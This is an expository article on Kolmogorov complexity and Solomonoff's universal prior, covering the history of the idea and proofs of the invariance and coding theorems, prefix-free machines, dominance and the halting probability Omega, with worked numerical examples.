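# Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior: how Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Levin made Solomonoff's idea precise

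## What a universal prior is and who worked towards it

A prior is the set of probabilities a person starts from before seeing any data. Bayes's rule, the standard method for learning from evidence, uses observations to revise these probabilities but does not supply the prior. In 1960 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior, a single prior for every problem whose data take the form of zeros and ones. His version had a mathematical gap, which took until the 1970s and the work of Andrei Kolmogorov, Gregory Chaitin and Leonid Levin to close.

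A small example shows how a prior is used in prediction. A string is a finite sequence of zeros and ones. Suppose a forecaster has seen the string 0101 and wants the chance that the next bit is 0. The forecaster can calculate this if every string has a weight, which is the probability that the sequence begins with that string. The chance is the weight of 01010 divided by the weight of 0101. Suppose the forecaster began with three hypotheses: the sequence is all zeros (probability 1/4), it alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 (probability 1/4), or it comes from a fair coin (probability 1/2). The string 0101 rules out the all-zeros hypothesis, so only the other two contribute to the weights. The string 0101 has weight 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/16 = 18/64, the string 01010 has weight 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/32 = 17/64, and the chance that the next bit is 0 is 17/18.

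Now suppose the true sequence is 001100110011 and so on. After three bits both of the forecaster's rules have failed and only the coin is left, so the forecast for every later bit is 1/2, even after a million repetitions. Bayes's rule multiplies starting weights, so a pattern that starts at zero stays there. The task is therefore to assign a weight to every finite string so that no computable pattern, meaning one that some program can generate, starts at zero. Nobody can write out all those patterns by hand, so Solomonoff's idea was to use the programs themselves as the list.

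Vitányi's obituary *Ray Solomonoff, Founding Father of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2010) describes using such a prior to predict a sequence whose odd-numbered bits come from coin flips and whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of pi. As the data grow, the predictions become almost certain for the pi bits and approach a probability of 1/2 for the coin bits, even if the forecaster isn't told that pi is involved or that half of the sequence is noise.

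### Programs, and why some never stop

A program is a finite list of instructions, and since a computer stores it as bits, a program is itself a string. The usual mathematical model of the computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. Each row of the table is a "state" of the machine. A universal machine can run any other machine's programs once its input specifies which machine to imitate. A laptop that emulates an old games console does much the same thing, but with limited memory.

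Some programs print a result and stop, or halt. Others run forever. The program "start at zero, keep adding one, and stop when the total is negative" clearly never halts, because the total only grows. Turing proved that no single method can correctly determine whether each possible program halts. Running a program and waiting can't show that it never halts, because even after a thousand years it may halt at the next step.

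This matters for a prior over all programs because some programs will never produce any output, and nobody can identify them all in advance. Suppose four programs each have a weight of 1/4, and we want to know the total weight of those that halt. We run them side by side, one step each in turn. If two halt within a minute, the estimate is 1/2. It may later rise to 3/4 or 1, but it can never fall, and while any program is still running, the computation doesn't show whether the estimate is final. A person might be able to work out which of four programs halt by inspecting them, but a universal prior covers infinitely many.

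Mathematicians call a quantity of this kind lower semicomputable. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, by Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, defines this to mean that an algorithm can generate fractions that approach the true value from below. A quantity is computable if an algorithm can give its value to any precision the user names. This is possible exactly when algorithms can approach the value from both below and above, but the universal prior can be approached only from below.

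### Three motives

Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction. He had studied physics in Chicago, where he discussed inductive inference with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and he hoped to repair what he saw as shortcomings in Carnap's theory. Vitányi describes an exchange at the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, held that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff replied that predicting how a sequence continues was not a problem of that form. McCarthy then suggested that a machine that produced the opening of the sequence and kept going might provide a reasonable extrapolation. The discussion stalled there. Many machines produce the same opening but continue it differently, and McCarthy's suggestion gave no way to choose among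 them.

Solomonoff's answer, in a technical report of 1960 and a two-part article of 1964, was to use every program that produces a string instead of choosing one. If coin flips supply the input to a universal machine, the chance of getting a particular 10-bit input is 1/1,024, and the chance of getting a particular 20-bit input is about one in a million. The prior probability of a string x is the total chance of all the inputs, or programs, that make the machine print it. This is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over those programs p, where |p| is the number of bits in p. Short programs contribute much more to the sum than long ones, which makes the prior a numerical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler explanation. The length of the shortest program for a string, which later became a subject of its own, appeared in Solomonoff's work as a by-product.

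The sum does not converge. Solomonoff's machine relied on markers to show where an input ended, and Vitányi explains that under this convention the result is not a probability. The remedy is to use programs whose own bits determine where they end, which Solomonoff did not have in this form. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) warns in its abstract that "few rigorous results are presented", and says that it seems likely, but is not certain, that the first of its four models is equivalent to the other three. In the body of the article, Solomonoff allowed that the main equation might turn out to be meaningless or inconsistent, in which case someone should modify it. Bienvenu and colleagues think that this lack of rigour helps to explain why the early work had so little influence. They add that a reader can extract from it a proof of the invariance theorem, which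 says that the choice of universal machine changes program lengths by at most a constant.

Kolmogorov came from probability theory, whose modern axioms he had published in 1933. He wanted to know how much information a single object contains, and was not looking for a prior. Older measures of information start from a range of alternatives. For example, Shen (2014) notes in *Algorithmic information theory* that five bits are enough to identify any of the 26 letters of the Latin alphabet, because there are 32 different five-bit strings. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory refined this approach by accounting for the probability of each alternative. *Inspiring, Enigmatic, Incomplete*, DeDeo's introduction to Kolmogorov's paper, describes the paper as written in the shadow of Shannon's and as an attempt to get beyond it.

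Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English translation of a Russian paper of 1965, accepted Shannon's approach for bulk traffic such as a flow of congratulatory telegrams, where frequencies can stand in for probabilities. He doubted that it made sense to place *War and Peace* in a set of "possible novels" and assign each a probability, and he had the same doubts about the hereditary information needed to reproduce a species of cockroach. He proposed dropping the probabilities and measuring an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. He recognised that nobody can calculate this length in general, since there is no fixed method for telling which programs will give a result. But the definition was exact, and Kolmogorov was the first to publish it together with a proof that a best programming method exists, up to a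 constant, though the prior still had no equally precise definition.

Chaitin arrived by a third route while still very young. According to Bienvenu and colleagues, he suggested in a 1962 school essay that a string is random if no program shorter than the string can produce it. In the summer of 1965, after a year at City College in New York, he wrote a paper the size of a small book. He published a condensed version as two articles, in 1966 and 1969.

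In his 1966 article *On the Length of Programs for Computing Finite Binary Sequences*, Chaitin measured a program chiefly by the number of states in a Turing machine's table. With three tape symbols (blank, 0 and 1), the hardest strings of n bits need about n/(2 log₂ n) states when n is large. The logarithm appears because rows of the table must refer to other rows, and these references take more bits as the table grows. The amount of information in a state therefore depends on the size of the table, which makes states a poor unit for a prior that halves a program's weight with every extra bit. In his 1969 article, Chaitin switched to a more general definition, the program's length in bits, which was the same as Kolmogorov's.

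Chaitin wanted to define a patternless string, but his illustration could have come from Solomonoff. A scientist watches a closed system that each second either emits a ray of light or does not, and records the results as thousands of bits, beginning 0110101110. A program that merely lists the observations is not a theory of them, but a much shorter program would be, and the shorter it is, the more pattern the scientist has found. Chaitin did not turn program lengths into probabilities for the next flash. Decades later he told Mind Matters (2021) that he had been fascinated by how most strings have no structure and yet one can almost never prove this of a particular string, whereas Solomonoff "was interested in artificial intelligence". In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Chaitin (2007) likewise puts the emphasis of his own work on the limits of what mathematics can prove.

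### Dates and credit

Solomonoff's priority is hardly disputed. His report dates from 1960, and Kolmogorov (1968), in *Logical Basis for Information Theory and Probability Theory*, named Solomonoff's article as the first publication of the idea that he knew of. Kolmogorov added that he had reached "similar conclusions" in 1963–1964, before he knew of that work. Outside evidence is consistent with his account. He gave a talk in Moscow in April 1963 on a complexity measure for finite binary strings, and the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf, who was studying with him, remembered learning of the definition in the autumn of 1964. Kolmogorov had been lecturing on information since 1961, but the titles of those talks do not show that he had the definition by then.

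Secondary accounts disagree about Chaitin's dates. The journal received his 1966 article in October 1965, some months after Kolmogorov's paper had appeared in Russian. In a footnote, Chaitin wrote that he had since learned of Kolmogorov's paper and that it contained essentially the same definition. Kolmogorov cited Chaitin in 1968 for independent work on random sequences. For Chaitin's 1969 article, Bienvenu and colleagues give November 1965 as the submission date, while a copy of Wikipedia's article *Kolmogorov complexity* gives October 1966, with revision in December 1968.

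The difference matters because Chaitin knew of Kolmogorov's definition by the time the first article was in print, in October 1966. The later dates probably belong to another paper. Chaitin published two articles in the same journal in 1969, in January and July, and a revision in December 1968 would have been very late for the January issue. If so, the November 1965 date is correct, and Chaitin has a good claim to have found the general definition independently.

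Solomonoff's work got little attention until Kolmogorov began citing it in 1968, and by then the central quantity was already known as Kolmogorov complexity. Vitányi asks whether "Solomonoff complexity" would be fairer, but concludes that the usual name is too well established to change.

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the prior itself precise. Kolmogorov had told him to read and cite Solomonoff, but Levin recalled that the lack of rigour frustrated him and that he soon gave up. Yet in 1970, in a long survey with Alexander Zvonkin, he defined the prior as a semimeasure, which obeys the rules of probability except that some of the probability may be missing. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, the online reissue of a 1984 paper, credits the discovery jointly to Kolmogorov and Solomonoff and calls the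 main idea deep. He also complains that the early definitions were technically inaccurate, with errors that were small compared with an object's complexity but large enough to obscure finer quantities.

For about twenty years these results were scattered across Russian and American journals, in conflicting notation. Kolmogorov wrote K for his measure in 1965 and H for the same measure in 1968. In 1993 Ming Li and Paul Vitányi published a textbook, *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*. They included almost every result then known, some only as exercises, and traced the results to their first publication. The book became the standard reference mainly because of that breadth. Its fourth edition, published in 2019, has 834 pages, and in 2020 the Textbook & Academic Authors Association gave the book its award for longevity. Li and Vitányi write C for Kolmogorov's original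 measure and K for the later version with self-delimiting programs, as many authors now do.

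## Choosing a reference machine: description length and the invariance theorem

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. For a machine T, the complexity C_T(x) of a string x is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes T print x and halt. If T has no such program, C_T(x) is infinite. In *Algorithmic Complexity*, a chapter of their textbook, Li and Vitányi (2008) put a blank on the tape before and after the program so that the machine can detect where the program ends. The blanks are not a problem here, but they are why these lengths do not yield probabilities.

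A machine that has short programs for one kind of string may need long ones for another. Combining machines can remedy this. With eight machines, for example, the first three bits of every program can specify which machine runs the rest. For any string, the combined machine then needs at most three bits more than the best of the eight. Kolmogorov's theorem of 1965 extends this trick to all machines at once.

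### The theorem and its proof

A Turing machine is a finite table of rules, so it is possible to list all such machines as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. A machine's number in the list is its index. By the invariance theorem, there is a universal machine U such that

C_U(x) ≤ C_T(x) + c_T

for every machine T and every string x. The constant c_T depends on T but not on x.

To prove this, let U read an index and then a program, and run the program on the machine with that index. If p is the shortest program for x on T, then U prints x when given T's index followed by p. So the shortest program for x on U is longer than p by at most the length of the index.

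Because there are infinitely many machines, the indices have no fixed length, and U needs a way to tell where the index ends and the program begins. Levin (1971), in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, used a simple code for such cases, which writes each bit twice and ends with 01. The index 10110 becomes 11 00 11 11 00 01. U reads two bits at a time, decodes 11 as 1 and 00 as 0, and stops at the first unequal pair. A 5-bit index therefore adds 12 bits, whatever string the program describes. If T prints a string from a 100-bit program, U can print it from 112 bits, and a million-bit program for T becomes a program of 1,000,012 bits for U. Other codes are slightly shorter. The code in Li and Vitányi's proof uses 11 bits for a 5-bit index, and one in Gács (2021), *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, uses 10.

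If a second machine V also satisfies the theorem, U and V can each simulate the other by adding a program of fixed length, so C_U(x) and C_V(x) differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x. Li and Vitányi illustrate this with two old programming languages, LISP, which suits symbol manipulation, and FORTRAN, which suits numerical work. A programmer can write a FORTRAN interpreter in LISP, so the shortest LISP program for a string is never longer than the shortest FORTRAN program plus the interpreter. The same holds with the languages exchanged. This is why authors fix one such machine as the reference machine and write C(x) without naming it.

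The theorem rests on two conditions. The first is that a computer must be able to carry out every description method being compared. If uncomputable methods are allowed, no method is best. Under any given method, for every number i, some string x_i needs at least i bits. Another method can use i, written in binary, as the description of x_i. The number 1,000,000 takes about 20 bits to write, so the second method describes in 20 bits a string that needs at least a million under the first, and the gap grows without limit as i increases. This argument doesn't contradict the theorem for U, because no program can produce the list of strings that are hard for U, so the second method would not be computable.

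The other condition is that U must take the second machine's program unchanged. Li and Vitányi describe a universal machine that accepts a program only if the user writes it out twice after the index. This machine can still run every program, but a description that takes a million bits on T takes more than two million here. The extra length grows with the program, so no constant can bound it.

### Upper bounds, counting and incomputability

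The theorem is mainly used to find upper bounds on C(x). We construct a machine that describes x briefly, then add the bits needed to encode the machine's index to the length of that description. A machine that copies its input to its output describes every string by the string itself, so C(x) ≤ |x| + c. If the copying machine has a 5-bit index, which takes 12 bits to encode, a string of a million bits has complexity at most 1,000,012. A machine that reads a number n and prints "10" n times gives a much lower bound for alternating strings. The number 1,000,000 takes 20 bits, so if this machine also has a 5-bit index, the two-million-bit string 101010… has complexity at most 32.

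Most strings allow no such saving. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n. A program that shortens one of them by more than 10 bits has fewer than n − 10 bits, and there are only 2^(n−10) − 1 programs that short. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of length n can be shortened by more than 10 bits. For n = 20, that is at most 1,023 strings out of 1,048,576. Bédard (2025) points out in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that the true number is lower still, because some short programs never halt, some print strings of other lengths, and some print the same string as another program. The same counting argument shows that at least one string of every length cannot be shortened at all. These bounds hold on every machine, with no unknown constant.

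C(x) is not computable. Suppose a program could compute it for every x. A larger program could then use it to go through all strings in order of length, compute the complexity of each, and print the first string whose complexity is above a million. Such a string exists because only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer. But if the larger program takes, say, 50,000 bits on the reference machine, it is a 50,000-bit description of a string that has no description of a million bits or fewer, which is a contradiction. If the program for C were longer, a higher threshold would give the same contradiction, because the threshold can grow much faster than the number of bits needed to write it. A trillion, for example, takes only 40 bits.

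The argument is a precise version of Berry's paradox. Bédard's wording is "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", which describes that number in 19 syllables. In English, the contradiction arises because "described" is vague. Defining a description as a program for a fixed machine removes that vagueness, so the contradiction must come from the assumption that C is computable.

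An algorithm can still approximate C(x) from above. It starts with the estimate |x| plus the copying constant and runs all shorter programs in parallel. Whenever a program shorter than the current estimate prints x, the algorithm lowers the estimate to that program's length. The estimate eventually reaches C(x), though again the algorithm can't generally determine when it has. As the estimate falls, the corresponding estimate of 2^(−C(x)) rises, so 2^(−C(x)) is lower semicomputable.

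Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, add that the procedure is far too slow for practical use, so people instead use the output length of an ordinary compression program such as gzip. Kolmogorov considered it a disadvantage that his definition ignores running time. Some objects have very short programs, but every short program for them takes a "thoroughly unreal duration" to run.

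### How large the constant can be

The invariance theorem puts no limit on the size of the constant. If a string s records 1,000 coin tosses, then by the counting argument C(s) is almost certainly at least 990 on the ordinary reference machine. But we can build an awkward machine that prints s when its program is the single bit 0, and that runs every program 1p exactly as the ordinary machine runs p. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* uses this construction with a string of a million bits.

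The awkward machine is universal, and the theorem applies to it just as it does to the ordinary one. Every string other than s has a complexity one bit higher than on the ordinary machine, while s has complexity 1 instead of about 1,000. The two measures therefore differ by at most a constant, as the theorem requires, but that constant is about 1,000 bits. Gács gives a more extreme example, in which every string has complexity 0 on some optimal machine, because that machine prints it from the empty program.

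We can raise complexities just as easily by making the machine skip the first million bits of its input and produce no output for anything shorter. The theorem still holds for this machine, but every string has a complexity of at least a million bits.

Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could settle the choice of reference machine "without explicit arbitrariness", but he expected the various reasonable choices to agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". He therefore treated the complexity of *War and Peace* as uniquely defined for practical purposes. He also reported that experiments at Moscow State University, in which people guessed how literary texts continued, gave upper estimates of 0.9 to 1.4 bits per letter. At one bit per letter, a novel of two million letters has a complexity of about two million bits, so a disagreement of 200 bits is one part in 10,000. He made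 no such claim for short strings, and he called it meaningless to ask how much information 0110 gives about 1100.

This is a sensible reply for novels, but it is an expectation rather than a theorem, and it depends on the word "reasonable", since the definition doesn't exclude the awkward machine. Even a few hundred bits can matter when the objects are small. If one explanation of some data takes 300 bits and a rival takes 400, a change of machine that can change description lengths by up to 200 bits can reverse their order.

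The theorem's guarantee depends on whether the machines are chosen before or after the string, as Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction*. If someone fixes two machines and then examines longer and longer stretches of a sequence, the difference between the two complexities per bit shrinks toward zero. With a constant of 1,000, the complexities can differ by as much as one bit per bit on a string of length 1,000, but by at most a thousandth of a bit per bit on a string of length one million. If someone chooses the machines after the string is fixed, the difference can be "literally anything". The prior can vary with the choice of machine in the same way, and the effect on predictions is a separate problem.

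The counting argument gives some protection in the first case. On any machine, fewer than 1 in 1,000 strings of length 1,000 have programs shorter than 990 bits. If someone builds a machine before tossing the coin, the chance that the result has such a short program on it is therefore less than 1 in 1,000. The awkward machine has a short program for s only because its builder had already seen s. But requiring the machine to be chosen before the data still doesn't determine which machine to use.

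### Attempts to find a natural machine

One way to choose a reference machine is to require a small one. Gács notes that limiting the size of the rule tables also limits the constants between the machines that remain. This would exclude the awkward machine, because its table has to contain s. But the size limit is arbitrary, and so is the kind of machine whose tables are measured.

John Tromp went further and proposed a particular language, binary lambda calculus, which he invented in 2004. It is a binary encoding of the lambda calculus, a notation from mathematical logic in which every program is a function. Tromp's page *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives its purpose as a "very simple and elegant concrete definition" of complexity. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) presents very compact interpreters for this language and a related one, and several explicit upper bounds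 on program size.

Once the machine is fixed, the constant in "plus a constant" can be calculated. Li and Vitányi, for example, calculate a constant of 8 for the bound C(x) ≤ |x| + c, and one of 2 for the rule that extra information never makes a string harder to describe. The constants for basic results can therefore be small, though this does not prove that the machine's language is the right one. Its elegance is a reason to prefer it, but another elegant language would give different constants, and no theorem establishes which language is better.

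Müller looked for a mathematical criterion instead. The awkward machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs all of s to imitate the awkward one, so perhaps unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to imitate. Müller turned this idea into a random walk between machines. After a machine reads one bit, it treats the remaining bits as some other machine would, and the walk moves to that machine. If both possible bits lead to universal machines, a coin flip decides between them; if only one does, the walk takes it. The walk always goes from the awkward machine to the ordinary one, because after reading a 0 the awkward machine can no longer imitate anything. If the walk settled into long-run frequencies, these would measure how natural each machine is, and averaging over all machines with those weights would remove the dependence on any one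 of them.

The walk has no stationary distribution over all universal machines, so the averages that Müller wanted do not exist. To show this, Müller constructed an endless chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, …. Each machine M_i reads i bits. If they are all zeros, the walk returns to an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it moves on to the next machine in the chain. The chances of moving on are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and their product is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least that probability of staying on the chain forever.

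Some smaller collections of machines do have stable long-run frequencies. In Müller's example, the machines share a reset word, a string of input bits that sends any of them back to one chosen universal machine. But the collection depends on the choice of word and machine. Any collection with stable frequencies can also be turned into another, equally stable one by applying the same computable relabelling of strings to every machine's output. If the relabelling only exchanges s with a string of 1,000 zeros, for instance, then s has the probability in the new collection that the zeros had in the old one.

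Müller argues from this that every attempt to remove the constants must fail, because data have no single correct encoding as strings. Someone who records the state of a gas may list either positions or velocities first, and a computable relabelling converts one record into the other. The theorems cover only Müller's own method, so they don't prove the wider conclusion. Excluding contrived relabellings, such as exchanging s with the zeros, while allowing a change in the order of a list would require a measure of how contrived a relabelling is. The obvious measure is the length of the program it needs, which again depends on the machine.

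## Making programs self-delimiting and turning lengths into probabilities

Complexities can't be turned into a prior just by giving each string x the weight 2^(−C(x)), where C(x) is the length of its shortest program on the reference machine. These weights add up to infinity, so they can't be rescaled to sum to 1. A string of n bits has complexity at most n + c, because the machine can copy it out, so its weight is at least 2^(−n−c). There are 2ⁿ such strings, so each length contributes at least 2^(−c) to the total, and there are infinitely many lengths. With Li and Vitányi's constant, c = 8, each length contributes at least 1/256, and the strings of up to 256 bits already weigh more than 1.

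Bédard shows that Solomonoff's sum over all programs is infinite even for a single string x. Some machine prints x whatever its input, so on the reference machine, the code for that machine's index followed by any string is a program for x. If the code takes 12 bits, x has 2ⁿ programs of length 12 + n, each with weight 2^(−12−n). Together, these programs add 1/4,096 to the weight of x for every n, so the sum grows without limit.

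Joining programs also creates ambiguity. If 0, 01 and 10 are all programs, then 010 could mean 0 followed by 10, or 01 followed by 0. Gács showed that no convention can remove this ambiguity without adding bits. There are 1,024 × 2^1,023 = 2^1,033 pairs of strings with a combined length of 1,023 bits, because the first string can have any length from 0 to 1,023. At least one pair therefore needs a program of 1,033 bits or more, although its two strings have separate programs that total at most 1,023 bits plus a constant. The ten extra bits record where the first string ends. Their number grows with the logarithm of the total length, so no constant bounds it.

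Both problems come from the blank that marks the end of a program. As Bédard points out, the blank is in effect a third symbol, and program length doesn't count it. The weight 2^(−|p|) is the chance of getting p from coin flips, but coin flips never produce a blank.

### Prefix-free machines

On a prefix-free machine, no halting program is the beginning of another. If 10 halts, then no extension of 10, such as 100 or 101, is a program. In *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory*, Chaitin reached this condition by thinking of a computer as a decoder at the receiving end of a communication line. Programs arrive as code words with no gaps between them, so the decoder must recognise where each one ends. His machine reads its program from left to right and can't go back. A run succeeds only if the machine halts on the program's last bit.

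The proof of the invariance theorem uses a list of all the machines being compared, but no algorithm can pick the prefix-free machines out of the list of all Turing machines. Gács solves this by modifying every machine on the list so that it drops a halting program if a beginning or an extension of that program halted earlier. Machines that were already prefix-free are unchanged, so the modified list includes them all. The same proof then gives a universal prefix-free machine. The prefix complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x on a fixed universal prefix-free machine, and choosing a different one changes K(x) by at most a constant.

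A picture shows why the weights now have a finite sum. Match each program p with the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with p. The program 0 gets [0, 1/2), 10 gets [1/2, 3/4), and 110 gets [3/4, 7/8). The interval for p has length 2^(−|p|). If one string is the beginning of another, its interval contains the other's, and otherwise the two do not overlap. The halting programs of a prefix-free machine therefore have separate intervals, and since these all fit between 0 and 1,

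the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all halting programs p is at most 1.

This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, if a list of lengths satisfies the inequality, some prefix-free set of programs has exactly those lengths. Laying the intervals side by side from the left, longest first, gives one such set. For example, the lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 give the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111.

Programs can now also be joined end to end. A machine can run a program for x, detect where it ends, and then run a program for y. The prefix complexity of the pair is therefore at most K(x) + K(y) plus a constant.

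Self-delimiting programs are longer than ordinary ones, but not by much. An ordinary program becomes self-delimiting if its length comes first, in the same bit-doubling code as a machine's index. For a program of a million bits, the length takes 20 bits to write and 42 to encode. In 1971, Levin gave a bound of about 2 log₂ C(x) extra bits, or about 40 here. His proof is a count. Give each string the weight 2^(−C(x))/C(x)². At most 2^a strings have complexity a, so together they weigh at most 1/a², and the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges. (His theorem concerned the logarithm of a universal distribution, which the coding theorem equates with K(x) up to a constant.)

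The length can also be coded more compactly by doubling only the bits of its own length. For a 20-bit length, this takes 12 bits to encode the number 20, followed by the 20 bits themselves, for a total of 32 bits instead of 42. Chaitin found that the maximum prefix complexity of an n-bit string is n + K(n), up to a constant, because a program has to convey the length n as well as the bits. Most strings of length n therefore now weigh about 2^(−n−K(n)), so all the strings of that length together contribute about 2^(−K(n)) instead of a fixed amount, and the contributions from all lengths have a finite sum.

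### From lengths to probabilities

Solomonoff's sum over programs now converges. Let m(x) be the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that print x on the universal prefix-free machine. If coin flips supply the machine's input, m(x) is the probability that it prints exactly x and halts.

A toy machine with four possible inputs, though far from universal, shows how this works. The letters a and b stand for any two strings.

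| Input | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | prints a | 1/2 |
| 10 | prints b | 1/4 |
| 110 | prints a | 1/8 |
| 111 | never halts | 1/8 |

The string a has weight 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, and b has weight 1/4. The remaining 1/8 belongs to no string, so the weights form a semimeasure and not a probability distribution. Running all the universal machine's programs in parallel approximates m(x) from below, so m is lower semicomputable.

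### The coding theorem

The coding theorem says that

K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1),

where O(1) is an error that stays within a fixed bound for every x. Half of this is immediate. The shortest program for x is one of the terms in the sum, so m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)).

The other half of the theorem is less obvious. Suppose a string has 2^500 programs of 1,000 bits each and nobody knows of a shorter one. Their combined weight is 2^(−500), so by the theorem the string must also have a program of about 500 bits. Chaitin proves this by building a new prefix-free machine that has such a program.

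The new machine runs all the programs of the universal machine in parallel and keeps a running estimate of m(x) for every x. For each x and n, it reserves a program of length n + 1 for x the first time its estimate of m(x) exceeds 2^(−n).

There is always enough room for these programs. Let N be the smallest n for which m(x) exceeds 2^(−n). Then x eventually has one program of each length N + 1, N + 2, N + 3, ..., and their intervals have total length 2^(−N), which is less than m(x). Since the weights m(x) add up to at most 1, the intervals for all x together have total length at most 1.

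On the toy machine, the weight of a is 5/8, which exceeds 1/2 but not 1, so a gets programs of length 2, 3, 4 and upwards, which take up 1/2 of the interval. The weight of b is 1/4, which exceeds 1/8 but not 1/4, so b gets programs of length 4 and upwards, which take up 1/8. Together, these programs fill 5/8 of the interval.

The Kraft construction lays out the longest intervals first, but here the machine may need a long interval after it has already reserved shorter ones. If 110 is the first toy program to halt, the weight of a appears to be 1/8, and the shortest program reserved for a has length 5. The machine reserves one of length 2 only when 0 halts. A careless layout could leave enough free space in total but only in pieces that are too small. For instance, reserving 00 and 100 uses 3/8 of the interval but leaves no room for a one-bit program, because each half is already partly occupied.

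Chaitin always takes the leftmost free interval of the right size, and he credits N. J. Pippenger with the proof that this never fails. Under this rule, the free pieces always have different lengths, all powers of 1/2, and they get longer from left to right. After a first request for 1/8, for example, the free pieces have lengths 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Suppose a request for an interval of length 2^(−n) fails. Every free piece must then be shorter than 2^(−n), and because the pieces all have different lengths, their sum is also less than 2^(−n). The requests, including the failed one, would then total more than 1, which is impossible.

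The new machine avoids reading past the end of a program by continuing to list reservations and reading another bit only when it finds a reserved program that extends what it has read so far. On this machine, x has a program of length N + 1. By the choice of N, m(x) is at most 2^(−N+1), so this program has at most −log₂ m(x) + 2 bits. The universal machine can imitate the new machine using a fixed number of extra bits, which completes the proof. The string b has the largest possible excess on the new machine, 2 bits, because its shortest reserved program has 4 bits and −log₂(1/4) is 2.

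Other proofs use other layouts. Gács, for instance, cuts consecutive slices from the unit interval and uses the largest binary interval inside each one. His shortest program can have up to four extra bits instead of two, which doesn't affect the theorem.

### Many programs or the shortest one

The theorem also bounds m(x) above by a constant times 2^(−K(x)). However many long programs a string has, they can't outweigh its shortest program by more than a constant factor. Chaitin adds that the number of programs within k bits of the shortest is at most a constant times 2^k, so there is a fixed limit on how many programs of the minimum length any string can have. Solomonoff's use of every program and the Occam-style use of the shortest one therefore give each string the same weight, up to a constant factor. That factor may still be enough to change which of two short strings with similar complexities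 has the greater weight.

Chaitin proved that the complexity of a pair is K(x) plus the complexity of y given the shortest program for x, up to a constant. If the machine receives x itself instead, the error can grow without limit, because K(x) cannot be computed from x. Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, shows that if we define the probability of x given y in the usual way, by dividing the weight of the pair by the total weight of all pairs that contain y, its logarithm no longer matches the complexity of x given y. The coding theorem does hold if we instead define the conditional version of m directly as a universal semimeasure for each y.

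### Dominance

The main reason to use m as a prior is that it dominates every lower semicomputable distribution on strings, including those with missing probability. For each such distribution ν there is a positive constant c such that

m(x) ≥ c · ν(x) for every string x.

To prove this, Bédard builds a prefix-free machine whose output has distribution ν. Whenever the estimate of ν(x) rises, the machine assigns x the next unused stretch of the unit interval, as long as the increase. Coin flips pick a random point in the interval, and the machine prints x if the point falls in one of x's stretches. The universal machine can simulate this machine after reading a fixed prefix. If the prefix has 12 bits, m(x) is at least ν(x)/4,096 for every x.

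Chaitin needed a longer proof of dominance because his definition of a universal machine was weaker. For every program on another machine, it required the universal machine to have a program of about the same length with the same output, but it allowed many programs to correspond to the same one. The combined weight of those many programs could then be lost, so he derived dominance from the coding theorem.

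A universal semimeasure can also come from a mixture of hypotheses, a construction that Vitányi attributes to Levin. The construction lists all the lower semicomputable semimeasures as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, gives each P_j a positive starting weight α_j, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and sums α_j · P_j(x) over all j. To make the list, it takes every lower semicomputable function and rejects any update that would push the function's total above 1. The mixture is at least α_j · P_j(x) for every j, so it dominates every semimeasure on the list. The mixture and the sum over programs dominate each other, so they agree up to a constant factor. This is the forecaster's calculation from the start of the report, with infinitely many hypotheses instead of three.

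No computable distribution dominates every other computable distribution, even up to a constant factor. Given a computable distribution μ, an algorithm can find, for each n, a new string x_n with μ(x_n) below 4^(−n), since only finitely many strings have at least that much probability. The distribution that gives each x_n probability 2^(−n) is also computable, and at x_n it is more than 2^n times as large as μ. This ratio grows without bound, so μ does not dominate it. In their 1970 survey *The Complexity of Finite Objects*, Zvonkin and Levin cited the same obstacle for measures on sequences as one reason to introduce semi-computable measures.

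The missing probability is also unavoidable. Gács notes that lower semicomputable weights are computable if they add up to exactly 1. Once the estimates total 0.999, none of them can rise by more than 0.001. A universal semimeasure is not computable, so its total must be less than 1. Dividing m by its total would give a true probability distribution, but no algorithm could approach it from below.

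The total of m over all strings is the halting probability, the chance that the universal machine ever halts on coin flips. Chaitin wrote it as ω in 1975, and it is now usually written Ω. The first n binary digits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. On the toy machine, the halting probability is 7/8, or 0.111 in binary. Someone who knows those three digits can run the programs until the total reaches 7/8. They then know that program 111 never halts, because it would bring the total to 1. No algorithm can produce all the digits of Ω, since they could be used to solve the halting problem. Chaitin also proved that the first n digits have prefix complexity of at least n minus a constant.

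### Who found what between 1970 and 1975

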